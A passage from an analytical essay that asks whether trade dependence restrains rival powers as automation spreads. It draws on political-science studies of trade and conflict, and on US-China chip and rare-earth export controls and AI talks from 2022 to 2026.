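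The United States and China have begun with much smaller steps. Their officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

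An incident channel could help in the kind of crisis that worried Gubrud. If an AI agent broke into a foreign power station, the two governments could use the channel to quickly find out whether anyone had ordered the break-in. The channel would help less with a shift in power, because a government that fears its rival's growth needs to verify what is happening inside the rival's laboratories and factories, and it can't do that just by talking to the rival's officials.

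## Does dependence on each other's goods hold rivals back?

Rivals that buy essential goods from each other have something to lose if they fight. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud predicted that molecular manufacturing would change this by gradually replacing international trade with local production from local materials. Countries would then lose "a powerful source of common interest in a stable world order" at the same time as they became able to exploit disputed parts of the oceans and space.

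In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Mike Treder, a co-founder of the think tank Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that the threat of mutual destruction and nations' growing dependence on each other had prevented a third world war. He thought molecular manufacturing would weaken both. A country that made all its own goods would have less reason to stay on good terms with others, and its rivals could hardly know how many weapons it could build.

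Gubrud expected some dependence to remain. Poor countries that live by selling labour or raw materials would lose their customers but still need foreign technology, and he thought the great powers might compete to control them. His claim about common interests therefore applies mainly to the leading powers. Both writers assumed that trade had helped keep the peace, an assumption political scientists have disputed for decades.

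### Do countries that trade fight less?

*Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) uses data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. It reports that when both states depended economically on their trade with each other, they were 43% less likely than a typical pair to have a militarised dispute in any one year. In a militarised dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

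Peace may also cause trade, since merchants avoid places where they expect fighting. Oneal and Russett tested whether adding past trade to a pair's history of disputes improved predictions of later disputes, and found that it did. They also cite an estimate that a dispute reduces trade between the two states by only 8%, which makes it less likely that conflict disrupting trade explains the whole pattern. But the same estimate weakens the idea that leaders keep the peace for fear of losing trade, because most disputes reduce trade only slightly, though a full war would presumably reduce it far more.

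Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that from 1870 to 1938, low or moderate dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely. She found no effect on wars, though her data contained only 14, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

The disagreement comes largely from how the two sides measure dependence (Morelli and Sonno, 2017, *On Economic Interdependence and War*). Oneal and Russett divide a country's trade with its partner by its national income, while Barbieri divides it by the country's total trade. If a country's foreign trade equals 2% of its income and half of that trade is with one neighbour, its dependence on that neighbour is 1% by the first measure and 50% by the second. If local production then replaced nine tenths of its trade with every partner, the first figure would fall to about 0.1% and the second would stay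 at 50%. Oneal and Russett's measure captures this fall, so it is better suited to testing Gubrud's claim.

Barbieri's study also did not account for the distance between countries. Neighbours trade more and quarrel more, so ignoring distance can make trade look dangerous when it is not. Russett and Oneal (1999) answered her and other critics in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, using data for 1950 to 1992, and maintained that trade reduced conflict. Most later studies that Oneal and Russett review agree with them, but the result depends on which other influences a study accounts for.

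### Trade with everybody else

A country has less to fear from losing one trading partner if it can buy the same goods elsewhere. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, built this into a model in which disputes turn into wars because neither government knows exactly how well the other would do in one. If the two countries are alike, their formula for the chance that a dispute escalates reduces to

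1 − (*g*/*V*)²,

where *g* is how much better off each country is in peace than in war, and *V* measures how much each government knows that the other does not. Suppose *V* is 20%, and peace makes each country 15% better off: 6 points because it avoids destruction and 9 because it keeps its trade with the other. These numbers are invented, but they show how self-sufficiency would work in the model.

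| Situation | *g* | *V* | Chance that a dispute escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country needs the other's goods | 15% | 20% | 44% |
| Other suppliers could replace two thirds of the lost trade | 9% | 20% | 80% |
| Both countries are self-sufficient | 6% | 20% | 91% |
| Both are self-sufficient and know less about each other's strength | 6% | 30% | 96% |

A self-sufficient country is in the same position as one with unlimited other suppliers. The last row adds Treder's worry that nobody would know what a rival's factories could produce. The table also shows why trade may matter little between nuclear powers that expect any war to become nuclear. The formula gives no chance of war once *g* is as large as *V*, and the destruction alone would make *g* that large.

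Martin and colleagues tested the model on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, leaving out those that involved only threats. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimated the average chance of a military conflict in 2000 at 4.46%. If trade between each pair had stayed at its 1970 level, the chance would have been 4.81%. If instead each pair's trade with everyone else had stayed at its 1970 level, it would have been 3.41%. With both at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67%, so three decades of growing trade had raised the risk by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 km apart, the effects were extremely small.

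In the model, trade with others is dangerous because it offers a substitute for the rival's goods. A country's own automated factories would offer the same substitute, so automation would make the country more independent of its rival even as it reduced both kinds of trade. A forecast that applied these results to trade figures alone would therefore wrongly predict that automation makes neighbours safer.

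The harmful effect of trade with other countries held up in nearly all of their tests, but the peaceful effect of trade between rivals was statistically weaker. Morelli and Sonno later combined the two in a single measure, the share of a pair's imports that come from each other. They found that pairs with a larger share had fewer disputes, again mainly when the two countries were close together.

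### Trade that leaders expect to lose

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about future trade than present trade. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, even if it trades little now, but a state that expects a rival to cut it off may attack while it still has the means.

Copeland gave a numerical example in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a published debate about his book. A country has an income of 100 without trade. Trade raises this to 110, but because the country now specialises, a sudden end to trade would reduce it to 85. Its true dependence is 25, more than the 10 it gained by trading. If it thinks trade will last with probability *p*, it can expect an income of 85 + 25*p*. If *p* is below 60%, it would have been better off never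 trading. If seizing what it needs would give it an income of 95, it prefers peace only while *p* is above 40%.

His main example is Japan, which in 1941 depended on the United States for most of its oil. When the United States cut off supplies, Japanese leaders thought their country might eventually recover, but that the oil-rich United States and Soviet Union would overtake it first. They tried three rounds of diplomacy, then attacked in December. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* also uses this case to explain why a weaker state that is still catching up may start a war if it depends on imports that an enemy could blockade.

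Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war between great powers from 1790 to 1991. Trade mattered in 30 of them, and he found that his theory fitted about 87% of those. But Benjamin Fordham pointed out that choosing only periods that ended in crisis or war leaves out rivals who stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, so the study cannot show how often trade prevented a conflict. Fordham also doubted that trade alone explains Japan's decision, because assassinations and other pressures had already removed many leaders who might have chosen differently.

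### If both sides expect to be self-sufficient

If Copeland is right, automation could affect rivals well before it arrives. Suppose trade with a rival is worth 5% of a country's income each year, and its leaders value each year 10% less than the one before. Trade that lasts indefinitely is then worth half a year's income to them. If they expect their own factories to replace that trade in five years, it is worth only a fifth of a year's income, so they already have less reason to protect it.

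However, a country that can soon replace its imports has less reason to seize them. If Japan had expected to make all its own fuel by 1942, the American embargo would have alarmed it much less. If two rivals become self-sufficient at the same time, they therefore lose one reason to keep the peace and one reason to fight. Which loss matters more depends on what else they are quarrelling about. Gubrud expected them to quarrel over unclaimed resources, which would become more valuable as factories multiplied.

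Unequal timing is more dangerous. If the leader becomes self-sufficient in 2032 and the follower in 2036, the leader can cut off the follower for four years while losing almost nothing itself. In Copeland's example, the follower's income would fall from 110 to 85. A follower that expects this may act before 2032, while the leader still needs its goods. The danger is even greater if the balance of power is also shifting quickly.

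### Why rivals may refuse a profitable deal

Trade usually benefits both sides, but not equally. The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued that states prefer to trade with allies because a rival can spend its gains on weapons. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple model to show that the state that gains less has to worry about its partner using the difference against it if war is a real possibility, but can ignore the difference if war is out of the question.

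An example shows how large the worry might be. Suppose two states have 100 units of resources each, trade would give A another 10 and B another 5, and the two then fight a war in which the winner takes everything. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources, B can expect 105 units on average with trade and 100 without it, so trade is worth it for B even if war is certain.

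Now suppose that small advantages are often decisive, so that the odds of winning rise with the tenth power of relative strength. Trade would lower B's chance of winning from 50% to 39%, and B could expect only 83 units from a war instead of 100. If B thought war was certain, it would refuse to trade. If it put the risk below about 23%, it would still accept, because it would probably keep its 105 units in peace. These figures ignore the damage done by war, and including it would make trade look somewhat better. If automated production lets a state turn a small lead into a much larger arsenal, rivals will have more reason to refuse trade that would make both richer.

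Refusing to trade is also a risk when there are more than two rivals, because if B turns A down and A trades with C instead, B falls behind both. Oneal and Russett cite James Morrow's finding that unequal gains should rarely prevent trade, even between potential enemies.

A leading state may even choose to accept the smaller gain from trade. Copeland observed that the state gaining more usually becomes more dependent on the trade. The United States could let China gain more because the resulting dependence gave China a reason to cooperate and gave the United States something to threaten it with.

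Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman examined such threats in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Trade and finance often pass through a few central points, and a government with authority over one of them can use it to watch others or cut them off. In 2012, for example, Western governments had Iranian banks disconnected from SWIFT, the Belgian network that most international banks use to send payment instructions. Lynn (2016) argued in *War, Trade and Utopia* that the harm from a break in trade does not prove that China and the United States will avoid war, and that deep industrial dependence could sometimes make conflict more likely.

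### Chips and rare earths since 2022

China and the United States have tested these ideas on each other since 2022. The United States and its allies control the hardest steps in making chips, and China controls most of the world's supply of refined rare earths, gallium and strong magnets. The table lists the main measures.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
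| 2023 | Extends the restrictions to slower chips designed for China | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Sharply raises tariffs and stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Raises its own tariffs and requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
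| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to firms at least half owned by listed companies | Announces licences for foreign goods that contain even traces of Chinese rare earths |

By May 2025, a month after China began requiring export licences, its magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters compared with a year earlier, and Ford had to close a car plant in Chicago for a week. Yet the United States had imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. A dependence of this kind would barely register in statistical studies that measure trade by its value.

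The American measures also hurt both sides. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on H20 chips, and its chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Each government could hurt the other, and both retreated several times. After talks in London in June 2025, China issued licences faster and the United States resumed sales of chip-design software, which it had stopped a few weeks earlier. Trump responded to China's October 2025 announcement by threatening an additional 100% tariff, but three weeks later he and Xi agreed to suspend the newest measures for a year. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better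 chip than the H20, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

The agreements left the most important restrictions in place. The United States still withheld Nvidia's newest chips, and China kept the rare-earth licences it had introduced in April. China's electronics industry relied on Taiwanese chips, but this dependence did not stop China from putting military pressure on Taiwan with large exercises around the island in April and December 2025. The September 2026 summit added talks on AI, but neither government announced a limit on its own AI development.

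### Did the restrictions slow the race?

The chip restrictions probably slowed China's AI companies, but nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been without them. Some of the effect was delayed because Chinese companies could still buy useful hardware. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which American firms could legally sell to China until October 2023. Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on older chipmaking machines they could still buy. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in early 2024.

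Both countries spent heavily to become less dependent on each other. China set up a chip investment fund worth about $47 billion in 2024. It also pressed chipmakers to buy domestic machines. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a price of $110 a kilogram for two key metals, nearly twice the market price. The company planned to open a large magnet plant in 2028.

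A country cut off by a rival looks for substitutes at once, but it may remain dependent on that rival for many years. When China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, Japan found other suppliers and developed products that needed less of them. More than a decade later, it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90% before the dispute.

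The dispute gives some support to the idea that mutual dependence restrains rivals. Dependence limited how far the two governments would go in harming each other's industries, but it did not stop them from racing. Each new restriction also gave both sides another reason to make their own supplies.

### When dependence can restrain rivals

Dependence has to be mutual, because otherwise the less dependent side can use it to make demands. In Copeland's example, one country would lose 25 units if trade stopped, and its partner would lose only 12. The partner has reason to carry out a threat to stop trading if it is refused anything worth more than 12 to it, and the more dependent country would give up anything worth less than 25 to keep the trade. If automation reduced the partner's loss to zero, it could make almost any demand up to 25. If both stood to lose 25, neither would have this advantage.

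A supplier also has power only while its customer can't replace it. If a country needs three years to build its own magnet plants and has six months of magnets in storage, it would be short of magnets for two and a half years if its supplier cut it off. If automated construction reduced the three years to six months, there would be no shortage, and the restraint would disappear even while the country still imported every magnet. How fast a country could raise its closure therefore matters as much as its present closure. By this measure, dependence on EUV machines should last much longer than dependence on magnets.

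Dependence on each other's goods holds rivals back only if both expect it to last and each would lose something it can't do without if the trade stopped. A large trade in toys and soybeans would restrain them less than a small trade in parts that keep their power stations running.

Rivals could deliberately preserve their dependence on each other. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that France and Germany could not prepare for war against each other. Two automated powers could agree that one would make all the chip-printing machines and the other all the magnets. Each would have to check that the other was not secretly building the plants it had agreed to go without. But inspectors would find nothing until it was too late to rely on the agreement if a government could build everything it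 needed in the last month before cutting ties.
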